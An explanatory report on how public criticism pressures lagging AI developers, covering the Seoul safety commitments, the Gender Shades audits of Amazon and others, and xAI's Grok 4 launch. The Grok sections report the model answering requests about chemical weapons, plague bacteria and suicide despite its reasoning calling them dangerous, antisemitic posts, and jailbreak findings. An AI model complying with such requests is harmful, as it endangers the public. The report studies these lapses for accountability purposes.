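# Public criticism from rival researchers and legislators as pressure on lagging AI developers

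## What critics asked for and how to tell whether it happened

Companies that build the most advanced AI models differ in how thoroughly they test a model before release and in how much of that testing they publish. A lagging developer is one whose protections or disclosures fall short of those of its leading competitors at the time. Researchers at those competitors, and sometimes legislators, have publicly criticised lagging developers by name, but these critics have no power of their own to force a company to act.

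In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. In such disputes the missing report sometimes appears a few weeks late. Critics can easily take credit for that visible change, but it is much harder to find out whether the company also tested its next model earlier, let outsiders examine it, or made the product itself harder to misuse.

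### Protections, and documents about protections

The harm at issue is mostly catastrophic misuse, meaning the use of an AI model to help cause mass harm, especially with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Safeguards are the protections against this in the product itself. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users ask and what the model answers, and monitor accounts and close those that show signs of malicious use. None of these is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers therefore combine several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses.

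A model card, or system card, is a document in which a developer publishes how it trained a particular model, what the model's limits are, which safety tests the developer ran, and the results. Cards vary widely in substance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the cards of models that anyone can download. Their safety sections often contain only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test method or any observed failures.

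A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for in models it has yet to build, and what it will do if it finds them. These commitments are usually conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add specified protections before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the twelve frameworks then in existence. All twelve include some protections at release. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

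Neither document is itself a safeguard, since a company could publish a long card for a model whose filters are easy to bypass, or run excellent filters and publish nothing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks between 8% and 34% on 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They warn that a company's real practice may be better or worse than its framework, and that outsiders cannot tell which without independent audits. Which company counts as lagging can also depend on whether one grades promises or conduct. Their ranking put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard covering a wider range of company conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

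Attempts to check conduct directly also depend on what companies report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) separates companies that have only published a framework from those that have "substantially implemented" one, but the second label is based on the companies' own survey answers. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score sixteen companies on pledges first made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The method gave no credit for undisclosed measures, so some of those eleven may have had good security that they kept secret.

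### The Seoul commitments

Critics in 2025 could appeal to a written standard, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek never signed. Some press reports misdate the summit. For example, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) puts it in February 2024.

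The copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, and the later disputes turn on these:

- **Paragraph I, on assessing risk.** Companies will assess the risks of their models at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system". They should consider results from outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate".
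- **Paragraph VII, on public transparency.** Companies will be open about how they carry out their risk management, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- **Paragraph VIII, on outsiders.** Companies will explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models.

The wording leaves companies a good deal of room. They also affirmed that they would publicly report what their models can and cannot do, but the text sets no deadline for a report on any given model and does not mention model cards. It does not define "deploying", which matters when a company opens a model to the public as a "preview" or "experimental" release. It also covers only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. OpenAI used similar language in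 2025, when it said GPT-4.1 had no safety report because it was "not a frontier model". Under Paragraph VIII, a company could comply without using any outside testers if it said so, but could be in breach if it used several and did not disclose it. This kind of nondisclosure is central to the accusation, which Google denies, that it broke the commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The companies did have a deadline for one obligation, which was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies without a framework and lists IBM and Samsung separately because each had published something related. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including IBM and Samsung, as having failed.

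The text describes the commitments as voluntary and provides no penalty or monitor. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the charge against Google, concedes in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that they were "not enforced in any jurisdiction". When the trade publication Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory rules, the government replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Several people who welcomed the pledge expected law to follow. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Hendrycks, speaking as xAI's adviser, said it helped lay a foundation for domestic regulation. California and the European Union have since passed binding laws that cover some of the same ground.

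An unenforced pledge may even do harm because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it can make a company that has changed nothing appear to have acted. In 2024, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, saw a more modest use for the Seoul text in helping the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and critics later used it in roughly that way.

### How criticism could work without legal force

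Public criticism may put pressure on a developer by making it harder to hire and keep staff. A researcher with offers from several developers may avoid the one with a reputation for carelessness, and existing staff may press for change or leave. Stelling and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Pressure from employees has an advantage over most other kinds because employees can see more than the company publishes, so a report with little substance is less likely to satisfy them.

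Customers are another source of pressure. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research conducted inside companies, lists long-term profit, corporate reputation and user demand among the arguments that staff think could win support for responsible AI work. It also describes companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Customer pressure seems especially likely to have this result, because a business choosing between two suppliers can check in a minute whether each has a model card but can't easily test how either model responds to persistent requests for help with a pathogen.

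A company's standing with officials matters if it wants government contracts or wants to be heard when governments write rules. Companies also face the threat of legislation. PauseAI wanted Google held accountable partly "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". This threat influences a company only if it thinks a bill might pass and opposes it. Legislators can make the threat more credibly than researchers because they vote on the bill.

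Comparison with competitors adds weight to all of these. Stelling and colleagues argue that once one developer commits to a measure, others can less easily call it impractical. They calculate that a company adopting the best practices found anywhere among its peers would score 54% on their criteria, three times the median of 18%. But if the leaders lower their standards, a lagging developer can catch up without improving. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger levels.

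### The critic who works for a rival

A researcher at a competing company knows which tests are feasible, roughly how long they take, and what a thin report leaves out. Marks drew on this kind of knowledge in asking which tests xAI had run on Grok 4, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for additional safeguards. But such a critic cannot see what the other company does internally, and Hendrycks's reply showed that a missing report is weak evidence that no testing took place.

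A rival researcher's employer stands to gain if customers and recruits turn away from the company being criticised. Boaz Barak of OpenAI acknowledged this when he criticised xAI. He had not wanted to post "since I work at a competitor", he wrote, "but it's not about competition", as Al-Sibai quotes him in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*. Readers cannot verify a critic's motive, but it hardly matters when the claim is that a model has no system card, because anyone can confirm that. It matters more when the critic says that a rival's product is dangerous, and more still if the critic ignores similar lapses at their own company. Nolan noted that OpenAI and Google had both released models before publishing their system cards.

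Legislators usually have no competing product, but they tend to rely on others for technical detail. For example, when sixty British parliamentarians criticised Google in a letter, PauseAI published the letter and set out the detailed case.

### Five possible responses

A company's response to criticism can fall on any of five steps.

| Step | What outsiders can observe | What remains uncertain |
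|---|---|---|
| 1. No response | No new document and no visible change | Whether the company tested or protected the model privately |
| 2. A late document | A model card or framework appears after the release | Whether the tests came before the release |
| 3. Documents on time at later releases | The next models arrive with their cards | Whether the cards contain much |
| 4. Named external testing | The company names the government institute or independent organisation that tested the model | What access the testers had, and whether their findings changed anything |
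| 5. Stronger safeguards, as measured by outsiders | Independent testers find the product harder to misuse than before | What caused the improvement |

The parliamentarians' requests to Google fall under steps 3 and 4. They wanted safety reports on a set timetable for every future release, with "deployment" defined as the moment the public gets access. They also wanted Google to name its outside testers, including any government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). Marks's complaint about xAI also began with missing documentation. Critics ask for documents because outsiders can see them, and because a late report makes people suspect the testing was late too. A company could therefore do everything its critics asked and leave its product as easy to misuse as before.

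The steps need not come in order. A developer may strengthen its filters without publishing anything, and then only outside measurement will reveal the change. Such measurement is difficult. Adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, can miss weaknesses, and Bengio and colleagues report that its results vary with who the testers are, how many rounds of attack they run and what tools the model can use. Two versions of a model are therefore comparable only if both faced much the same test.

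At every step, it also matters whether the change lasted, meaning that it is still present in the developer's next major releases, after attention has moved on. One good model card published while journalists are asking for it is weak evidence that the developer has changed its usual practice.

It is harder to tell whether the change would have happened anyway. A company may always have meant to publish a card once its model left the preview stage, or a new law may have required the document. The company's own tests may have prompted the protections. In 2025 several developers, in line with their frameworks, added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, about six months after making a pledge, what they did that they would not have done without it. Without such a report, the best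 available evidence is the timing of a change and a comparison with developers that nobody criticised.

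## Amazon and facial analysis, 2018 to 2021

This seems to be the only case in AI where researchers have compared companies that critics named with companies they didn't name. The products were face classifiers, and the harm was discrimination, not catastrophic misuse. The case is still useful because researchers measured the products before and after the criticism.

### The Gender Shades audit

In spring 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial products that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, sold these products to software developers as part of larger face-analysis packages.

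Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, had to build their own test dataset because existing collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. In one US government collection, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the subjects. The researchers gathered official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many women sit in their parliaments and because typical skin colour differs sharply between the African and Nordic countries. A dermatologist graded the faces on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers counted the three lightest grades as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

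Overall, the products classified between 87.9% and 93.7% of faces correctly. But Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, Megvii's 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. According to *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019), submitted to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the error rate reached 47% for women with skin types associated with blackness, compared with 50% for random guessing.

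Photographs from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution, which could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were good and consistent and the members' skin types varied most. There, Microsoft's product classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

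The auditors released their results in stages, much as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. This gave the companies about seven weeks' private warning before The New York Times published the names on 9 February 2018. Buolamwini presented the work at a conference two weeks later.

### The repeat test

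On 21 August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto retested the three products on the same photographs. They added Amazon's Rekognition and a product from Kairos, a small face-recognition company. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) found that all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and that each product had become much more accurate for darker-skinned women.

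| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |

IBM's product still failed on about one darker-skinned woman in six, but all three companies had reached the top step of the five-step scale, an improvement in the product measured by outsiders. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

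### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

The comparison supports a causal reading mainly because Amazon's and Kairos's error rates for darker-skinned women in August 2018 were within or close to the range that Microsoft, Megvii and IBM had shown in May 2017. If the whole industry had been fixing this problem anyway, say because better training data had become available to everyone, Amazon should have improved too, since it had resources comparable to IBM's and Microsoft's. IBM and Microsoft also referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The improvement was greatest for the group the audit had singled out, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the error rate for lighter-skinned men was already close to zero and could hardly fall.

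Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Either company could have improved as fast as the other three from a worse starting point. The comparison also covers only five companies, so one engineering team's release schedule could have changed the result.

The auditors did not assign companies to the two groups at random. They picked the first three largely for their market position and because anyone could try their products. They added Amazon after learning that it was promoting Rekognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore already knew about the problem, and Amazon was under public pressure. The Intercept (2018) reported in May of that year on a congressional letter with twelve requests for information about Rekognition, including data on racial and gender bias. Neither company was an unaffected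 comparison. General awareness might do little until a company's own error rate is published. But Amazon had had only three months since the letter when it was audited, and Microsoft and Megvii each took about six months to release their updates.

IBM was much quicker, releasing its new version after 66 days. If the count starts from the private notice in December, that was only two weeks after the newspaper story. IBM had probably begun the work before the public criticism started, so some of the credit should go to the private warning from people who were clearly going to publish.

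A company could also have trained its product to pass this particular test. The auditors say they had not shared the benchmark with anyone before the repeat test, but the first page of Gender Shades offers it for download, and the paper explains how to rebuild it from public photographs. IBM built its own version. The companies may therefore have improved more on photographs of parliamentarians than on faces in general. A product that guesses sex more accurately also does not necessarily match identities more accurately, and matching is the task that matters most to police. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

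Naming the companies probably sped up the fix, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there are no starting figures for the unnamed companies.

### Amazon disputes the result

The repeat test cannot show how Amazon responded to being named, because the auditors took their measurements in August 2018 and published them in January 2019. Amazon first responded publicly by attacking the study. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, called the paper and the press coverage "misleading".

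Wood's first objection was that the auditors had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition offers facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as sex or whether someone is smiling, and facial recognition, which police use to match a face to a particular person. The distinction is fair, but Buolamwini replied that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias.

He also complained that the auditors had not stated a confidence threshold. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and Amazon advised police to ignore any match below 99%. A threshold can greatly reduce the measured error rate. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, against the auditors' 17%, because it counted only answers above 99% confidence. But a recommended threshold protects people only if customers apply it. A sheriff's office in Washington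 County that used Rekognition told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

Finally, Wood wrote that the auditors had used an outdated version, and that Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. Amazon had tested the newer version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in how accurately it classified sex. But he gave no error rates, and Amazon had sorted the faces by ethnicity rather than skin type, which Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided doing because skin colour varies so widely within ethnic groups. Amazon may well have fixed the problem, but readers could not compare its result with the 31%.

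IBM responded in a friendlier way than Amazon. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) quotes IBM's description of "a very fruitful relationship" that informed a new database of one million face images. The database caused a separate problem because IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) later warned that well-meant audits can harm the groups they aim to protect.

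### The researchers' letter and the letters from Congress

In spring 2019, AI researchers published an open letter calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. Metz and Singer's *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* reported at least 25 signatories, and Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* later put the number at around 45. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. Others worked for Google and Microsoft, which compete with Amazon in cloud computing.

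The letter's signatories answered Wood on technical grounds. They argued that many researchers regard facial analysis and facial recognition as closely related, and that developers can train one on data collected for the other, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. Their main demand, that Amazon stop selling Rekognition to police, did not depend on the error rate. They made it because no law or required standard prevented misuse, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*.

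Critics of Amazon had links to its rivals throughout the episode. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she helped audit its product, which had the lowest overall error rate of the three. She had moved to Google by the time she signed the letter. Raji was a research mentee at Google when the Amazon results appeared, as Inquirer reported in *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*. These ties mattered less than they might have, because a sceptic could check the numbers with similar photographs and an ordinary developer's account.

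In July 2018 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software. It falsely matched 28 of them, disproportionately members of colour, with arrest photographs. Two members demanded a meeting with Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive. Three of the misidentified members asked how Amazon tested for accuracy and bias and which government agencies used the product, according to The New York Times (2018).

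Amazon replied, but in November eight members wrote again to say that the company had "failed to provide sufficient answers", as quoted in TechSpot's *Lawmakers still seeking details on Amazon's facial recognition software*, and to ask for the results of any internal bias tests. In a June 2020 letter, one of the eight, Gomez (2020), still listed that request as outstanding. Legislators had by then questioned Amazon for more than a year and a half without getting the results, which the company had good reason to publish if its tests were as good as Wood reported.

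### The pause on police use

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced that it would stop police from using its facial recognition for one year. Organisations searching for trafficking victims and missing children could continue using it. Amazon's reason, given in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, was that Congress appeared ready to regulate the technology and might need the time. The statement didn't mention the audit, the researchers' letter or the protests. ITPro's *Amazon halts police use of its facial recognition tech* notes, however, that the announcement followed two weeks of intense demonstrations over the murder of George Floyd by a police officer on 25 May.

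The timing strongly suggests that the protests tipped the decision. Amazon had defended sales to police through two years of criticism, and Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* called the pause a reversal. IBM and Microsoft also announced that month that they would not sell facial recognition to police, and IBM left the market. The three companies had reacted to the audits very differently, so a shared shock explains why they all acted within a few weeks better than the audits do. Amazon's stated reason is consistent with this, since the protests had themselves prompted lawmakers to look again at police use of the technology.

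The earlier critics probably deserve credit for what Amazon chose to give up. The protests were about police violence, and facial recognition might not have been an obvious concession without the audits, the ACLU test and the researchers' letter. In May 2019, Buolamwini had asked Congress to halt police adoption until rules were in place, which is almost the same thing. But the critics did not get everything they wanted. Gomez wrote that the announcement's ambiguity "raises more questions than answers", according to BloombergQuint's *Lawmaker Questions Amazon Over Facial Recognition Amid Protests*.

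In May 2021, with the one-year pause almost over and still no federal law, Amazon extended the pause until further notice.

### Why the accuracy complaint was easy to act on

The auditors found that Amazon's product misclassified the gender of 31% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Anyone could understand that figure, and it takes no expertise to see that a product has mistaken a woman for a man. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse do not produce such a clear figure, because the results of adversarial testing vary with the tester and it takes an expert to judge whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon. Critics of a face classifier can also publish every photograph it got wrong, whereas publishing a successful request for help with a pathogen might itself do harm.

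Repeating the test also took few resources: 1,270 photographs and the access that any paying developer had. Outsiders can test a public chatbot in much the same way, and checking whether it refuses plainly dangerous requests takes little effort. But the company may close the tester's account, as account monitoring should when someone sends such requests. Training to the test is also a more serious problem for chatbots, because people seeking dangerous help reword their requests, while faces do not change to defeat a classifier. A classifier that has improved on one set of faces has probably improved somewhat on similar ones.

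The greatest difference is how the fix affects the business. When the three named companies reduced their errors for darker-skinned women, their overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, and they had a better product to sell. Stronger misuse safeguards cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists or security researchers, and most customers never see the benefit. In this respect, safeguards are more like the pause on police use, which meant turning customers away, than the accuracy fix, which the named companies made within seven months. Amazon accepted the pause only after two years of criticism and a summer of mass protest.

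## xAI and the release of Grok 4

xAI had already promised part of what researchers at rival companies wanted when they criticised it in July 2025. By signing the Seoul commitments, it had agreed to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025, and it published a draft on 10 February, the day the summit opened. The draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) named several public tests of dangerous knowledge but gave each limit as "X%" followed by an example. xAI wrote that it would set the real limits in a later version and that it expected the framework to apply only to "future models not currently in development". Grok 4 was released in July, so work on it had probably begun by February, in which case the draft did not cover it.

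xAI said it planned to publish an updated version within three months. In May the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the company had let the 10 May deadline pass, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The update came on 20 August, 102 days late, so this first complaint had no quick effect.

### The launch

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as PolitiFact reported. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI later traced the posts to a few lines in Grok's standing instructions. Those lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human.

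Late on Wednesday 9 July, Musk and his researchers presented Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream. According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, Musk called the model "Ph.D. level in everything", and nobody mentioned the previous day's posts. The model went on sale immediately, without a model card. Nolan noted that xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either.

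The posts came from an earlier version of Grok and were offensive speech, which is a different failure from helping someone build a weapon. The press often treated the two events as one. The posts made xAI's safety practices a news story in the week Grok 4 came out, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rival researchers' criticism from that of the scandal.

### An outsider's test

On 10 and 11 July, a user of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked Grok 4 for help with dangerous things. The user's post, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), describes detailed answers to requests about chemical weapons, an illegal drug, plague bacteria, terrorist propaganda and suicide. The user got these answers without jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording that get past a model's refusals. In several cases, Grok's visible reasoning described the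 request as dangerous or illegal, but Grok still answered it.

This was one person's informal test, though anyone with a $30 subscription could have repeated it. The post gives no count of the requests Grok refused, and no chemist or biologist checked whether the instructions would work. The user did not test advanced biological weapons and conceded that the nuclear answer had little practical use. Still, a developer that had trained its model to refuse such requests would not expect it to answer them in plain language, so even a handful of failures is strong evidence that the safeguards at launch were very weak.

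### What Barak and Marks alleged

Marks posted his criticism on 13 July, judging by the ID of the post linked in KnowTechie's *Top AI researchers warn against xAI's 'reckless' safety culture*. He mainly alleged that xAI had launched Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing", and that this broke with the practice of other major developers. He also pointed out that the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on political subjects such as Israel and Palestine, a behaviour xAI had not documented.

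Marks conceded that OpenAI and Google "have issues" with their own safety reporting, but wrote that they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", whereas "xAI does not" (quoted by Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible"*). That claim went further than his evidence, which was only that xAI had published nothing.

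Barak, who was on leave from Harvard to work on safety at OpenAI, made a broader complaint in the same week. He called the handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and listed several faults:

- xAI had published no system card and no results from tests for dangerous capabilities.
- Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, so it was "unclear if any safety training was done".
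- Grok's new companion mode, which offers users a virtual partner to talk to, took existing problems of emotional dependence and tried to "amplify them".

Barak was more careful than Marks about testing, since "unclear" allows for tests that outsiders could not see. He declared his conflict of interest at the start and credited OpenAI's other competitors, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, with publishing safety information. This slightly reduces the concern about bias, because someone who only wanted to win customers for OpenAI had no reason to praise four rivals. His concessions were smaller than Marks's. He said that DeepSeek's R1 model "can be easily jailbroken" but at least sometimes required a jailbreak, and he described emotional dependence as a problem "we currently have", which presumably includes OpenAI's own chatbot.

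Barak's employer, OpenAI, had something to gain that week. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and announced that it was applying its strictest biological safeguards so far. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes Barak as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without them. The contrast with xAI flattered OpenAI, but it had some substance. OpenAI sent every prompt about biology through extra checks and gave UK AISI early access. UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and OpenAI fixed all seven before release. OpenAI was therefore meeting the standard that Barak was holding xAI to.

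### How xAI answered

xAI did not respond when Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would appear. PolitiFact got no reply either when it asked what the company was doing about hate speech. The nearest thing to an answer was the denial from Hendrycks, who also directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. He called it "false" that xAI had done no such testing.

One reason to believe Hendrycks is that he helped write several of the tests xAI later reported, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the MASK honesty test, so he knew how to run them. Another is that xAI's draft had named those two tests in February. But his statement addressed only Marks's strongest claim. A company can test a model, find that it knows a great deal about virology, and still release it without adding safeguards. The LessWrong user's results suggest that xAI did something like this.

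xAI was under little commercial pressure to say more. In the week of the criticism, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Transformer also reported that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, and that xAI was seeking money at a valuation of $200 billion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #125* that ordinary commercial pressure could get companies to fix hateful speech, because the solutions were known. The same should be true of refusing plain requests for weapons, but the largest customers and investors did not apply the pressure.

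### OpenAI's own late and missing reports

OpenAI had itself broken the norm that Barak criticized xAI for breaking. In February 2025 it launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, without publishing a system card. Fortune (2025) reported the delay, which lasted about three weeks. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that sells adversarial testing, then found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to allow intentional misuse.

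The retort weakens one part of the criticism, Marks's claim that xAI broke with practices "followed by other major AI labs". Those labs commonly published a card on the day of release, but skipped it when it was inconvenient. On documentation alone, xAI did more for Grok 4 than OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, because it eventually published a card, 42 days after launch.

The rest of the criticism still stands, because people could confirm without relying on Barak that the card was missing and that Grok answered requests about nerve agents. xAI also could not use OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1, that it was not a frontier model, because xAI was advertising Grok 4 as the smartest AI in the world. A delay does more harm when the model has weak safeguards, since users are exposed to an unprotected product while outsiders wait to learn what it can do.

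The hypocrisy charge mostly weakens the critics. It weakens Barak more than Marks, who worked for neither OpenAI nor Google and had admitted those companies' lapses. The charge could still have reduced the effect of the criticism, because a company that sees its accusers miss their own deadlines may reasonably conclude that missing one has few consequences.

### The model card of August 2025

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, reports three groups of tests. The first measured how readily the model goes along with harmful requests. xAI wrote thousands of queries that showed a clear intention to commit a crime, translated them into several languages, and used another AI model to judge the responses. Grok 4 answered almost none of them. The rate rounded to 0% without a jailbreak and was at most 1% with one. The result was worse when the model could use tools to act on a request.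 On AgentHarm, a public set of malicious multi-step tasks, it went along with 14%, and xAI was not using jailbreaks in that test.

The second group measured tendencies such as lying and political bias. The third measured dangerous knowledge, with the safeguards switched off. The table lists those scores beside the example limits in the February draft.

| Test | What it measures | Example limit, February draft | Human experts | Grok 4, business version | Grok 4, web version |
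|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory virology | 15% | 22.1% | 60% | 71% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 20% | 38.4% | 47% | 44% |
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 65% | Not given | 87% | 88% |
| CyBench | Hacking challenges | 30% | Not given | 43% | Not tested |
| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous computer security | 50% | Not given | 79% | Not tested |

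Grok 4 exceeded all of these limits, but this was probably not a breach. The figures were only examples, and under the draft xAI would judge its safeguards adequate if the model scored within the limits, which suggests that xAI meant to test with the safeguards on. That would also explain why the limits were so low, since GPT-4, released in 2023, had already scored 82% on WMDP-Bio. Grok 4's score is also only roughly comparable with the human virologists' 22.1%, because Grok 4 answered only the questions without images, while the draft gives the experts' figure as a score on a test that combines images and text.

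xAI was candid about what the scores meant. It wrote that Grok 4's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", and it did not argue that the model was too ignorant to be dangerous. Its case for calling the risk of malicious use low therefore rested on the safeguards, at least for biological and chemical weapons. This bears on an argument that had broken out under the LessWrong post in July, where one commenter dismissed refusals of this kind as "safety theater" and said that a company could not be negligent for leaving them out. Whatever one thinks of that view, xAI did not share it in August. By its own account, weak safeguards on Grok 4 would be a serious problem.

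### When the filters arrived

According to the card, xAI used AI-based filters to reject requests about biological and chemical weapons in both the business and web versions of Grok 4. Its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, also told Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests and watch for jailbreaks. xAI did not say when it introduced any of these safeguards. Its test results describe the product as it stood in August, so they cannot show what customers bought on 9 July.

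Outside observations fill in much of the sequence:

- **10 and 11 July.** Grok 4 answered the LessWrong user's requests about chemical weapons and plague bacteria.
- **15 July.** The user reported that xAI had added crude filters, apparently triggered by keywords, for chemical, biological and self-harm requests. They did not stop any of the methods in the original post.
- **20 August.** xAI dated the model card that described its filters.
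- **Late August.** Grok 4 still answered a direct request about making a nerve agent, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.
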